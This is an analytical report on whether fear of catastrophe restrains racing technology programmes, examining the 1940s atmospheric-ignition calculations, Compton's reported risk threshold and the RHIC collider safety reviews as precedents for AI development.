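# Technology races and the nuclear precedent: does fear of catastrophe restrain development when a rival may win?

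## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A technology race is a contest in which two or more parties develop the same technology, each expecting to be worse off if another gets it first. In some races, the people doing the work have also believed that the technology might cause a catastrophe. This report asks whether that belief makes them hold back when doing so may let a rival win. Much of the evidence comes from the nuclear weapons programmes that began in 1939, but the question now also applies to artificial intelligence (AI). AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* points out that some experts who work, or used to work, at the laboratories building the most capable AI systems warn that AI could end in human extinction.

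An early case dates from the summer of 1942. Arthur Compton ran the University of Chicago laboratory then responsible for the physics of an American atomic bomb. In May, according to Sandia's *Early Thermonuclear Weapons Development* (1969), he asked J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist at Berkeley, to compile data on the nuclear reactions that fast neutrons produce. Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theorists. One of them, Hans Bethe, recalled on Web of Stories that their study lasted about two months and that Edward Teller was "very much there". Teller had calculated that the bomb's heat might start nuclear reactions in the nitrogen of the air, and that these might spread through the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer took a train to tell Compton in person. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how Compton met him at the station and drove him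 to a holiday house on Otsego Lake in Michigan to discuss it.

The two men also feared that German physicists were building a bomb for Hitler. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, they decided that they had to press ahead and estimate the danger as they went. A physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, retelling the story decades later, said that Bethe went away for an hour and came back calling the danger "rubbish". Nobody stopped work, and whether the episode counts as restraint depends on how "restraint" is defined.

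### Fission, fusion and the first tests

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus when a neutron, an uncharged particle, strikes it. The split releases energy and, on average, between two and three new neutrons. Each of these may split another nucleus, so in a large enough lump of the right material the reaction multiplies until the lump blows itself apart. Uranium-235 is the rare form of uranium that can sustain such a reaction with fast neutrons. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), the official record of the Los Alamos laboratory, written in 1946 and 1947, puts the energy in one kilogram of uranium-235 at roughly that of 17,000 tons of TNT.

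In fusion, light nuclei join into heavier ones and release energy. Because nuclei repel each other, they need enormous heat to fuse. The wartime estimate for deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, was about 400 million degrees, and the theorists proposed using a fission bomb as a detonator to reach it. Such a weapon is called a thermonuclear, or hydrogen, bomb. Hawkins and colleagues write that deuterium releases about five times as much energy as the same weight of uranium-235. They add that a large mass of deuterium is no harder to ignite than a small one, which mattered a good deal later. Teller's worry about the air concerned the same process, set off unintentionally. From here on, "atmospheric ignition" means the feared self-spreading fusion of nitrogen nuclei in air, started by the heat of a nuclear explosion.

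A bomb's yield is the energy of its explosion, measured in kilotons or megatons (thousands or millions of tons) of TNT. Wiescher and Langanke put the first test, code-named Trinity, at 20 kilotons and the Soviet "Tsar Bomba" of 1961 at 50 megatons, 2,500 times as much.

Two pairs of dates, American and Soviet, establish the order of events. The American dates come from the same article. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010) dates the first successful Soviet fission test to 1949. The Soviet hydrogen bomb dates from 1955. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) reports that British scientists learned the key to hydrogen-bomb design from the debris of that year's Soviet test.

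| Country | First fission test | First two-stage thermonuclear test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 (Trinity) | 1952 (Ivy Mike) |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 1955 |

"Two-stage" means that a fission explosion first compresses and heats a separate charge of fusion fuel. Both countries had burned some fusion fuel in earlier tests of other designs, so other lists may give earlier dates.

### Races and dangers

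A perceived race is a race that one party believes it is in, whether or not the rival is competing. The American bomb project began with such a belief. Gosling describes how Leo Szilard, Teller and Eugene Wigner, all refugees from Hungary, felt responsible for warning Americans that German scientists might get the bomb first. President Roosevelt approved uranium research in October 1939 because he thought the country could not risk leaving such a weapon to Hitler alone. The Germans were little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning, but the Allies did not learn this until an intelligence mission in 1944. For five years, American decisions followed the belief that Germany might get there first. Anyone asking whether fear restrained those decisions has to start from what the decision-makers believed, and consider the truth about the rival only afterwards, to judge whether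 the hurry was necessary.

A party that thinks it is racing treats every pause as a loss. In the spring of 1942, Roosevelt told his science adviser Vannevar Bush that time was "very much of the essence", in an exchange reproduced by HistoryNet. A crash programme followed, meaning a development effort given top priority and funding so that it would finish as early as possible. Los Alamos expected to have enough uranium and plutonium for a weapon after about two years. Hawkins and colleagues write that, once that time came, the laboratory had to count each month's delay as a loss to the war.

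"Fear of catastrophe" is a looser expression than "race", and it covers at least three dangers which push a racing party in different directions.

A nuclear explosion that ignited the atmosphere would destroy everyone. This is the clearest example of a shared danger, a harm that falls on all parties whichever of them causes it. A party that expects ignition gains nothing by being first, and a rival's bomb would be as fatal to it as its own. It would have good reason to stop, and even to warn the enemy. The dispute is therefore entirely about how probable ignition is.

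Testing or deployment can also do harm gradually. The main nuclear example is fallout, the radioactive debris that explosions scatter. Wiescher and Langanke note that weapons tests doubled the proportion of radioactive carbon in the world's atmosphere in the 1960s, so this danger is also shared. But one more test adds little to the total, and the country that carries it out gets all of the military benefit and only part of the harm. A government can therefore want everyone to stop testing and still want to carry out its own next test.

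Use in war differs from both because somebody has to decide on it and the harm falls first on the target. Fear of this danger can speed up a race. In 1939, Szilard and his colleagues asked for an American bomb because they dreaded a German one. The same fear can also be a reason to hold back, if a party comes to think that its own progress will provoke the rival into building more. The Los Alamos historians already separated ignition from use in war. After dismissing ignition, they turned to "more immediate and less spectacular global dangers", meaning mass destruction and radioactive poisoning from bombs used in war.

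Many of the people in this history were calm about one danger and alarmed by another, so a document showing that a scientist feared igniting the atmosphere doesn't show how he weighed fallout or war.

### Restraint, and when to credit fear with it

Restraint here means stopping, delaying, limiting or paying to check a development that the party could have continued unchanged. Examples of all four are easiest to find outside the weapons programmes, in the cases that AI Impacts describes. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a cancer-causing virus into bacteria of a kind that live in the human gut, but his colleagues persuaded him to stop the experiment. In 1974 a committee under Berg asked for a moratorium on certain experiments of this type, and biologists delayed them until a conference the next year. The conference limited the research, allowing most of it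 under strict guidelines and ruling out work with highly dangerous organisms. Brookhaven National Laboratory paid for a check in 1999, when its director had a committee of physicists examine whether a new particle collider could destroy the planet. Construction had gone ahead, and the collider began operating the following year.

A check is the least demanding of the four. It restrains development only if a bad result would change the plan; a party that would continue whatever the result gains only reassurance. It therefore matters whether anyone set a risk threshold in advance, meaning the probability of catastrophe above which the work must stop. Compton later claimed to have had one.

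Any of the four can also be conditional, meaning that a party keeps up its restraint only while its rivals also hold back or stay behind. Conditional restraint usually relies on verification, a way for one party to check that another is keeping to a limit.

Secrecy does not count as restraint, though it can look similar. Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction in 1933 and kept it quiet because of its possible military use. In early 1939 he pressed Enrico Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to keep their findings secret too (Ord 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*). Joliot-Curie's team published in March and April anyway, and by the end of April the German war office had a secret project. Szilard wanted to slow the rival, not his own side, and by August he was helping Albert Einstein draft the letter that urged Roosevelt to support the research.

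When a party does hold back, fear is only one possible reason. Three tests guard against giving it too much credit:

- The party could have gone on. A programme that had run out of uranium, money or ideas restrained nothing.
- The party gave the danger as its reason at the time. Memoirs alone will not do, since people who worked on terrible weapons have motives for remembering scruples, or for forgetting them.
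- No cheaper explanation suffices. If cost, infeasibility or the absence of a rival would have produced the same decision, fear adds nothing to the account.

The German project shows why these terms are needed. Germany never pursued a bomb with conviction. Nautilus attributes this to German scientists' doubts that they could deliver a bomb in time to affect the war, and says the money and effort went into the V-2 rocket. It is also doubtful whether Germany could have built a bomb at all. Hitler's armaments minister, Albert Speer, wrote that he had asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without end and had got no clear answer, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of the Earth turning into a glowing star. His account suggests that fear of ignition may have restrained Hitler, but it comes from a memoir written in 1970, 25 years after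 the war.

The journey to Otsego Lake is slightly better evidence that fear changed what people did, since the Americans could have gone on without a calculation. The evidence that they took the danger seriously does not rest on memory alone. The Los Alamos history, written within about five years, records that ignition received "the most careful attention" in the early period. The lakeside conversation is less well documented. It comes from Compton's 1956 memoir, and retellings differ even on the year. Nautilus dates Oppenheimer's departure from Los Alamos to July 1943, a year too late for an alarm that arose among the Berkeley theorists in 1942. Part of the work also has a simpler explanation than fear. Hawkins and colleagues say that the Berkeley group spent a considerable part of its time on deuterium fusion as a possible weapon, so its members would probably have studied how fusion spreads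 anyway. Fear therefore accounts for some extra calculation and a long train ride. In the terms above this was a check, and the bomb project continued while the theorists carried it out.

### The size of the record

Developers have rarely feared both a catastrophe and a rival. AI Impacts looked for times when scientists had considered whether their own research might end the world and found five: the atomic bomb, gene-splicing experiments, a particle collider, radio messages to possible extraterrestrials, and AI. Only the bomb and AI clearly involve a rival the developers feared.

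The last of the five needs two more terms. Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. The extinction warnings are mostly about systems much more capable than people, while companies build and sell frontier AI. People in the AI race disagree about how soon frontier AI might lead to superintelligence.

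Historians know the nuclear cases well because governments kept files and later opened them, and because many participants lived to give interviews. Ord chose to study the atomic bomb partly for that reason, but he warns against reading its history as a map and compares it to another traveller's account of "a nearby land". Choosing cases by their records leaves others out. The Los Alamos report on ignition stayed secret until the 1970s, and other programmes may have files that are still closed. A scientist who quietly dropped a frightening idea in its first week probably left no file, which would hide successful restraint. Projects in which nobody thought to ask about the danger are missing too, and they would be evidence against restraint. No one could write the history of a case in which the world ended. The cases in the following sections can therefore show that a given response to fear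 is possible, and sometimes why it happened. They can't show how often people in a race respond that way, because they are too few and the reasons they survived in the record are too particular.

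## Could an atomic bomb have ignited the atmosphere?

An atomic bomb could not have ignited the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, had estimated as much before the Trinity test of July 1945, and three of his colleagues wrote out the full argument in 1946. Physicists did not measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse until the early 1950s, so the calculation behind the first test used a guess for its most important quantity.

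### The wartime estimates

*The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) names eight people who attended Oppenheimer's Berkeley meeting in July 1942, where the worry about igniting the atmosphere took shape. One of them, Emil Konopinski, suggested there that tritium, a heavier form of hydrogen than deuterium, might make a better bomb fuel. Oppenheimer summed up the meeting in a memorandum of 20 August, which is still classified. Chadwick and Reed (2024), in *Introduction to Special Issue on the Early History of Nuclear Fusion*, describe the memorandum as surprisingly optimistic about a hydrogen bomb. That September, Compton wrote with awe about the power of such a weapon, and they suspect the reason was his talk with Oppenheimer about igniting the air, though they call ignition itself "a red herring".

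According to Wiescher and Langanke, Bethe estimated that the first bomb would produce neither the temperature nor the pressure needed for ignition. But because he had no measurements of the reactions involved, they think he could not strictly call ignition impossible. Bethe remembered more certainty in a 1991 interview, which undefined314 quotes on the website Physics Forums. He said that Teller had given the problem to Konopinski at Los Alamos, and that Konopinski's work put the question "really at rest". The interview is weak evidence of what anyone thought in 1945, because Bethe was speaking 46 years later and did not, in that passage, separate wartime work from what Konopinski wrote afterwards. The official Los Alamos history, written within about two years of the test, is somewhat better evidence, though it was also written after the bomb had gone off.

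The fullest version of the argument is *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (Los Alamos report LA-602), which Konopinski, Teller and a technician named Cloyd Marvin wrote in 1946.

### Why nitrogen was the reaction to fear

Ignition here means a nuclear reaction rather than ordinary burning. Two nitrogen nuclei would have to collide hard enough to overcome their electrical repulsion and then rearrange into other nuclei. Most of the air is nitrogen, and Wiescher and Langanke explain that a nitrogen-14 nucleus breaks up more easily than an oxygen-16 nucleus. In the worst case that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller considered, the reaction produces a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) and releases 17.7 million electronvolts of energy. Burning one carbon atom releases about four electronvolts.

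The light alpha particle would carry about 15 of the 17.7 million electronvolts. It would collide with other nuclei and heat them until some of them fused too. Unlike fission, fusion in air would have to spread by heat, as a forest fire does. The reaction would stop unless each newly heated region gained energy faster than it lost it.

Air also contains possible fuels other than nitrogen. Oxygen, carbon and the rare gases would yield comparatively little energy. Hydrogen needed more thought, because a bomb exploding over the sea could raise clouds of steam and put far more hydrogen into the air than it normally holds. But a hydrogen nucleus and a nitrogen nucleus present a smaller target to each other than two nitrogen nuclei do, and one of the two reactions energetic enough to matter requires nitrogen-15, which is scarce. The fragments of one fusion might also react with fresh nitrogen.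 Physicists had already measured how often neutrons do this, at least up to moderate energies, and even at its peak the reaction was about sixteen times less likely than LA-602 assumes nitrogen fusion to be.

Physicists express the likelihood of a nuclear reaction as a cross section, the target area that one nucleus presents to another, measured in barns (one barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). Nobody had measured the cross section for nitrogen fusing with nitrogen. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller made the deliberately pessimistic assumption that any two nitrogen nuclei that touched would fuse, which gives about 2 barns. In one version of the calculation, they applied this figure at every energy. In another, they reduced it for slower nuclei, which can get through the electrical barrier only by quantum tunnelling.

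They made other assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They credited every fusion with the full 17.7 million electronvolts, although some outcomes release less. Their first evaluation assumed that the fragments deposited all their energy locally, although many would escape from a small region. They also left out uncertain effects that might have cooled the air further. If nitrogen failed to burn under these assumptions, it would be even less likely to burn in the real atmosphere.

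### Energy gained and energy lost

The gain can be written as a short formula:

energy gained per nucleus per second = ½ × n × σ × v × Q

Here n is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air (about 4 × 10¹⁹), σ is the cross section, v is the average speed at which nuclei approach each other, and Q is the energy released by one fusion. The factor of ½ is there because each fusion uses up two nuclei.

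The most important temperature in LA-602 is 10 million electronvolts, or about 116 billion degrees; physicists often express very high temperatures as energies. Nitrogen nuclei that hot approach each other at roughly 6 per cent of the speed of light. If the cross section for fusion is 2 barns, each nucleus would fuse after about 7 microseconds on average. The air would gain about 1.3 million electronvolts of energy per nitrogen nucleus each microsecond.

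The energy losses come from electrons. At such temperatures, the air's atoms separate into bare nuclei and loose electrons. When an electron swerves past a nucleus, it emits an X-ray, which carries energy away. Physicists call this radiation bremsstrahlung, German for "braking radiation".

Nuclei share energy with one another more quickly than with the much lighter electrons, so the electrons stay cooler and radiate less. Treating the electrons as if they were as hot as the nuclei would therefore overstate the energy lost to radiation. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller instead set the electron temperature at the point where electrons receive energy from the nuclei as fast as they radiate it. With the nuclei at 10 million electronvolts, the electrons are at only a few hundred thousand.

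The safety factor is the rate at which the air loses energy divided by the rate at which it gains energy. When the factor is above 1, the air cools. At low temperatures, electrical repulsion keeps nearly all the nuclei apart, and the losses are at least thousands of times the gains. As the temperature rises, fusion speeds up much faster than radiation, and the factor falls. At a temperature just above 10 million electronvolts, it reaches about 1.6, with the air losing about 2.1 million electronvolts for every 1.3 million it gains.

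This was the only feature of the result that the report called "disquieting". The gain is proportional to the cross section, so a true value above about 3.2 barns would have eliminated the margin at that temperature. That would have required nuclei to fuse without quite touching, which was unlikely, but the possibility explains why the three wanted the cross section measured.

The safety factor of 1.6 is for air at 116 billion degrees, so it does not mean that Trinity came within 60 per cent of igniting the atmosphere. *Descriptions of Nuclear Explosions* puts the maximum temperature of a fission weapon's residues at several tens of millions of degrees. If they reached 30 million, the air in the calculation would still be nearly 4,000 times as hot. The safety factor also isn't a probability, so nobody can compare it directly with the threshold that Compton later claimed to have used.

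The argument looks vulnerable where it counts X-rays as an energy loss, because they carry energy away only if they escape, and around a real bomb many do not. *Descriptions of Nuclear Explosions* explains that the surrounding air absorbs a weapon's X-rays within a few feet, and Wiescher and Langanke note that the Trinity fireball was opaque and held its heat in. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller thought that air at the temperatures they were considering would be highly transparent. They added that if it were not, the trapped radiation would also take up energy, in an amount that rises with the fourth power of the temperature.

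By a rough calculation, if every nitrogen nucleus in a region of air fused and none of the energy escaped, nearly all of that energy would end up in the radiation, and the region would settle at about 16 million degrees. That is about 1/7,000 of the temperature at which the safety factor fell to 1.6, so trapping the X-rays would not keep the reaction going.

### How much air a bomb would have to heat

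The burning region must also be large enough, because in a small pocket of hot air the alpha particles escape before they have shared their energy. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller estimated that an alpha particle would travel about 57 metres before sharing its energy, and they took a sphere of that radius as the smallest region that could keep burning.

Such a sphere holds about 776,000 cubic metres of air, containing about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. The average energy of a particle is one and a half times the temperature, so at a temperature of 10 million electronvolts each nucleus carries about 15 million electronvolts. The nuclei together would need 6 × 10³² million electronvolts. A kilogram of uranium or plutonium releases about 5 × 10²⁶ million electronvolts if every nucleus in it splits, so heating the nuclei in the air would take 1.2 million kilograms. Including the energy needed to heat the electrons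 brings the total to about 1.5 million kilograms, the figure in LA-602.

Trinity fissioned about one kilogram. Even the figure of 1.5 million assumes that all the bomb's energy would heat this one sphere. According to the report, at most 1 per cent would, since a fission bomb puts most of its energy into radiation. The table compares these requirements with two actual bombs, using the wartime figure of 17,000 tons of TNT per kilogram fissioned.

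| Case | Energy (megatons of TNT) | Fissile material that would release it (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Trinity, 1945 | 0.02 | 1.2 |
| Tsar Bomba, 1961 | 50 | 2,900 |
| Heating the 57-metre sphere, no energy wasted | about 25,000 | 1.5 million |
| Heating the same sphere with 1 per cent of the bomb's energy | about 2.5 million | 150 million |

On the more realistic assumption, Trinity fell short by a factor of more than 100 million.

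Konopinski, Marvin and Teller thought a hydrogen bomb might be more dangerous. Deuterium nuclei carry too little charge to make electrons radiate efficiently, so less of the energy would turn into X-rays inside the weapon. Deuterium also releases about five times as much energy as the same weight of uranium-235, so roughly 300,000 kilograms could supply the energy in the table's third row. As a liquid, that much deuterium would fill nearly 2,000 cubic metres, which agrees with the report's statement that the bomb would need more than 1,000 cubic metres, about the volume of a large house.

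### What the report left open

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller expected that even if someone built a bomb of that size, a further source of cooling would put out the reaction within a few hundred metres. X-rays escaping a large ball of hot air collide with fast electrons and on average take energy from them, the reverse of the effect for which Arthur Compton had won a Nobel Prize. This cooling grows stronger as the burning region grows.

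According to the report's abstract, ignition temperatures would require bombs which "greatly exceed the bombs now under consideration". Wiescher and Langanke quote this remark and read the abstract as leaving the danger open for more powerful bombs. But they omit the next sentence, which says that even with such bombs the scattering of X-rays "will make a chain reaction in air impossible". That sentence appears in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

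LA-602 concluded that it was unreasonable to expect nitrogen fusion to spread through the air, but its closing page qualified this conclusion. The report had modelled the burning as a simple flat front, and it allowed that "some other less simple mode of burning" might sustain itself. It also noted that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might still cause a worldwide catastrophe through its shock and radioactive contamination. It called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and no satisfactory experiments supported it.

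These reservations should carry very little weight for Trinity, because any other mode of burning would still have needed nitrogen nuclei to fuse at temperatures that a bomb can produce, where they hardly fuse at all. The request for measurements was reasonable for the much larger weapons that Teller wanted to build, because the abstract's "impossible" rested on a cross section that nobody had checked.

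### The Oak Ridge measurements

In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator that could measure fusion between medium-weight nuclei, including nitrogen with nitrogen and oxygen with oxygen. Alexander Zucker, a young physicist who helped make the measurements and later directed the laboratory, noted that for security reasons nobody told the experimenters directly why the data were needed. The results provided a check on the earlier work, showing that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than was assumed in the 1946 report. The safety factor is inversely proportional to the cross section, a measure of how readily nuclei fuse, so halving the assumed value would raise the minimum safety factor from 1.6 to 3.2.

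This work had other motives besides fear. Wiescher and Langanke write that the Oak Ridge programme also measured reactions of deuterium and tritium to inform Teller's plans for a hydrogen bomb. Some astrophysicists had wondered whether nitrogen fusion mattered in stars. But nitrogen and oxygen are useless as bomb fuel, and Wiescher and Langanke attribute the accelerator to the ignition question, so the work is a fairly good example of restraint in its mildest form.

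The timing is less impressive, because Zucker and his colleagues published their measurements in 1953, after the United States had exploded Ivy Mike, its first two-stage thermonuclear device, in 1952. Weapons designers may well have seen preliminary results before the test. If they had not, they tested the kind of bomb LA-602 had singled out without the data the report had called for.

### Why larger bombs did not change the answer

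Wiescher and Langanke say that atmospheric ignition remained a concern throughout the testing programme, even after the calculation, and that rising yields reduced the estimated margin of safety. The second claim is true of the energy margin. Trinity released about one millionth of the energy needed to heat the 57-metre sphere if none were wasted, and the Tsar Bomba released about one five-hundredth.

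The ratio of loss to gain, though, depends on the air's temperature and composition, not on the bomb's yield. A larger bomb heats more air, but not to anywhere near 116 billion degrees. Wiescher and Langanke estimate that the heated air reaches a few million degrees. Even the 400 million degrees that the wartime theorists thought deuterium would need is only about 1/300 of the 116 billion required.

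Underwater tests raised a somewhat different problem. Alpha particles stop sooner in a denser material, so a smaller region could keep burning, and water holds far more hydrogen than air does. Scientists also considered whether oxygen nuclei in the sea might fuse. The ocean's composition is its main protection. Oxygen-16 is harder to fuse than nitrogen and yields less energy, and ordinary hydrogen fuses extremely slowly even at the centre of the Sun. When a letter to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists revived the fear in the 1970s, the journal's editor wrote that fusing ordinary hydrogen, unlike fusing deuterium, takes temperatures and pressures comparable to those inside the Sun.

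The same letter led the government to ask Roger Batzel, director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California, for a new assessment. According to Inside Science, Batzel replied that neither the air nor the sea could sustain such a reaction, even after an explosion of "unrealistically high yield". In 1979 the physicists Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood published a more general analysis in Physical Review A. They derived conditions necessary for a nuclear detonation to keep spreading through a layer of air or water, and concluded that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could meet them. This largely closed the gap that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had left, because the conditions did not depend on one simple picture of how the burning would spread.

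Wiescher and Langanke say the government declassified LA-602 in 1979, but other accounts give 1973. Inside Science traces the public fear to a magazine article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after talking to Compton. At least 14 years therefore passed before the public could see the calculation that answered it.

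## How small a risk of extinction was small enough to proceed

In her 1959 article, Pearl Buck also reported that Arthur Compton would have stopped the bomb project if calculations had shown more than about three chances in a million that an atomic explosion would vaporise the Earth. She wrote that the result was slightly lower and the project continued. According to AI Impacts, this is the only documented attempt by anyone on the project to set an acceptable limit for the risk. The evidence that Compton worked to such a limit is poor, but if he did, a bad enough result would have ended the American bomb project.

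### Where the number came from

Many retellings misstate Buck's figure of three in a million. The science journalist John Horgan gives it as "one in three million" in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, as does PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. That is a ninth of the risk Buck reported, so it makes Compton seem more cautious than he does in Buck's account. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), a paper on supervising AI, gives three in 100,000, which is ten times Buck's figure.

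The main reason to believe Buck is that Compton never publicly disputed her account. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that Compton could easily have disowned the statement, and had good reason to if it made him look willing to gamble with humanity's survival. He lived for another three years and was still lecturing in the month before he died.

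Hans Bethe thought that Buck, who had no scientific training, had completely misunderstood Compton. Nautilus questions how much of the interview took place, because many of her quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, almost word for word. The overlap suggests that the dramatic lines were Compton's own, but it is weaker evidence that the number was his, since Buck gave it in indirect speech. The number also fits badly with the best-known of those lines, in which Compton preferred "the slavery of the Nazis" to gambling with mankind's survival, because that line, taken literally, rules out accepting any risk at all.

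No one could have calculated a result "slightly less" than three in a million, either. Kent notes that the 1946 Los Alamos report gives no probability of ignition and no way to derive one. In April 2000 he asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary. Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and called it "far, far too large". Bethe had also told Horgan in their 1991 interview that Compton never saw the calculations.

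Kent still takes the figure seriously as a record of what Compton considered tolerable in a war against Hitler. That seems reasonable if the figure describes Compton's attitude in the late 1950s. It is weaker evidence of a rule that governed the project between 1942 and 1945, because it comes from a single second-hand report 14 years after the test.

### Bethe's "simply impossible"

In 1975, Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics at the University of Illinois Medical Center, cited Buck's figure of three in a million in "The Ultimate Catastrophe," an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He described a runaway reaction that would burn the air and the oceans and melt the planet to its core. Bethe replied the following year, in a passage quoted by Inside Science: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Bethe also opposed nuclear war, but he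 thought there were enough good reasons to oppose it without adding a false one.

Scientists at Livermore then repeated the calculation with better computers. According to a comment by the historian Alex Wellerstein, published in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023), they found that starting the reaction would require an ocean with 20 times its actual deuterium and a weapon of 200 million megatons, four million times the yield of the Tsar Bomba.

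Bethe was right about the physics, and nobody's doubts can change whether nitrogen burns in a bomb's heat. But people also use probabilities to express how sure they are, which depends on what they know. Someone who has only half checked whether a large number is prime can sensibly give odds, even though the answer is fixed. Compton was in a similar position in 1942. He had heard an alarming report from Oppenheimer, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen fuses, and he had to rely on other people's calculations. Three in a million could have been a fair measure of his remaining doubt, although the catastrophe was in fact impossible.

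### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this doubt as a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X if A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument holds. Suppose it puts this at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument contains a serious flaw, and one chance in 1,000 of catastrophe if it does. Multiplying these gives one in a million, so the reader's total risk is about 1,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the experts have made a mistake.

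The same formula can reconcile Bethe with Compton. If the argument is sound, ignition is impossible and the first term is zero. Someone who puts the chance of a serious flaw at one in 1,000, and the chance of ignition given such a flaw at three in 1,000, gets a total of three in a million. These inputs are invented, and nobody knows what Compton would have chosen.

One in 1,000 is a modest estimate of how often scientific arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every paper received the scrutiny given to those in top journals. Physicists make serious mistakes too. In March 1954, Los Alamos tested Castle Bravo, a device its designers expected to yield between four and eight megatons. It yielded 15 because their model had left out the contribution of lithium-7, one of the materials in the fuel.

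Ord and colleagues sort such errors into three kinds: a wrong theory, a wrong model of the particular case, and a mistake in the calculation. The Castle Bravo error was in the model. Pessimistic assumptions, like those Konopinski, Marvin and Teller used for nitrogen, protect against a badly measured quantity but much less against a process that nobody has included in the model. The 1946 report's reservation about other modes of burning was therefore worth including.

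One objection is that a flawed argument could overstate the risk as well as understate it. This is true for middling probabilities, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. Another objection is that some doubt always remains, so no experiment could ever pass. Ord and colleagues reply that independent arguments reduce the doubt, because all of them would have to fail together. They also see no reason to worry about dropping a pencil, since it has no plausible way to destroy the world and not dropping it seems just as likely to do so.

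Atmospheric ignition had a proposed mechanism, which physicists later checked in several ways. In addition to the Oak Ridge measurements, Wellerstein reports a 1951 review in which Teller asked the physicist Gregory Breit and his group to rework the problem from first principles. They found better ways to think about it but reached essentially the same conclusion. Trinity also fell so far short of heating enough air that the probability of ignition stays low even if the argument contained a modest error. For anyone who understood the calculation in 1945, three in a million was probably much too high an estimate, as Bethe said, though the probability was still slightly above zero.

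Physicists have sometimes claimed far more certainty than any argument can provide. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who helped assess the safety of CERN's particle collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference.

### Seven thousand deaths, or 120

For one person, a three-in-a-million chance of death is about the risk of a skydiving jump. For extinction, AI Impacts multiplies the same probability by the 1945 world population of about 2.3 billion and gets roughly 7,000 expected deaths. That figure is an average over many imagined repetitions, since the real outcome would be either no deaths or 2.3 billion.

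Kent proposes judging such a figure by asking whether the project would be acceptable if it were certain to kill that many people. A wartime government might well have accepted 7,000 deaths, given that it thought the alternative was a Nazi bomb. But Germany surrendered two months before Trinity, and the risk also fell on everyone in neutral countries. The figure of 7,000 also leaves out future generations. Kent roughly guesses that 10¹⁷ people might live if humanity lasts as long as the Earth, and three in a million of those is 300 billion.

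In 1999, with no war to justify haste, physicists published figures of their own. Brookhaven was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together. Some people feared that the collisions could create strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds in ordinary nuclei. A stable, negatively charged strangelet might attract and absorb nuclei, growing until it consumed the planet. Frank Wilczek drew attention to the idea in Scientific American, and although he called a disaster "not plausible", reporters took up the story. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) lists him among the four physicists whom Brookhaven then asked for a safety review.

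In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues relied mainly on several separate theoretical reasons why the collider could not make a dangerous strangelet. They also pointed out that cosmic rays have been striking the Moon for about five billion years, and that some of those collisions resemble the collider's. Since the Moon has not turned into strange matter, the chance per collision must be very small. The upper limit on the risk depends on how similar the collisions have to be. If iron nuclei colliding at lower energies are a fair comparison, the risk over the collider's ten-year life is below two in 100 billion. If the energies have to match, the limit rises to one in 100,000. If the nuclei also have to be as heavy as gold, the Moon's survival gives no upper limit.

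In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) at CERN looked at stars instead. Cosmic rays occasionally collide with each other in space, and any slow strangelets they produced would end up inside new stars and destroy them in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, so Dar and colleagues put the risk below two in a billion per year of running the collider. They called this bound "safe and stringent" and added that it was safe to run the collider for 500 million years. Kent objected that this was a plain mistake, because a yearly risk at the bound would make the destruction of the Earth more likely than not over that time.

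The table gives expected deaths for each figure, using a population of 2.3 billion for Compton's and six billion for the others.

| Figure | Probability of catastrophe | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Compton's threshold, according to Buck | 3 in a million | 7,000 |
| Moon, iron at matching energy | below 1 in 100,000 over ten years | below 60,000 |
| Supernovae | below 2 in 100 million over ten years | below 120 |
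| Moon, iron at lower energy | below 2 in 100 billion over ten years | below 0.12 |
| Kent's limit, ignoring future people | well below 1 in 10¹⁵ per year | well below 0.000006 per year |

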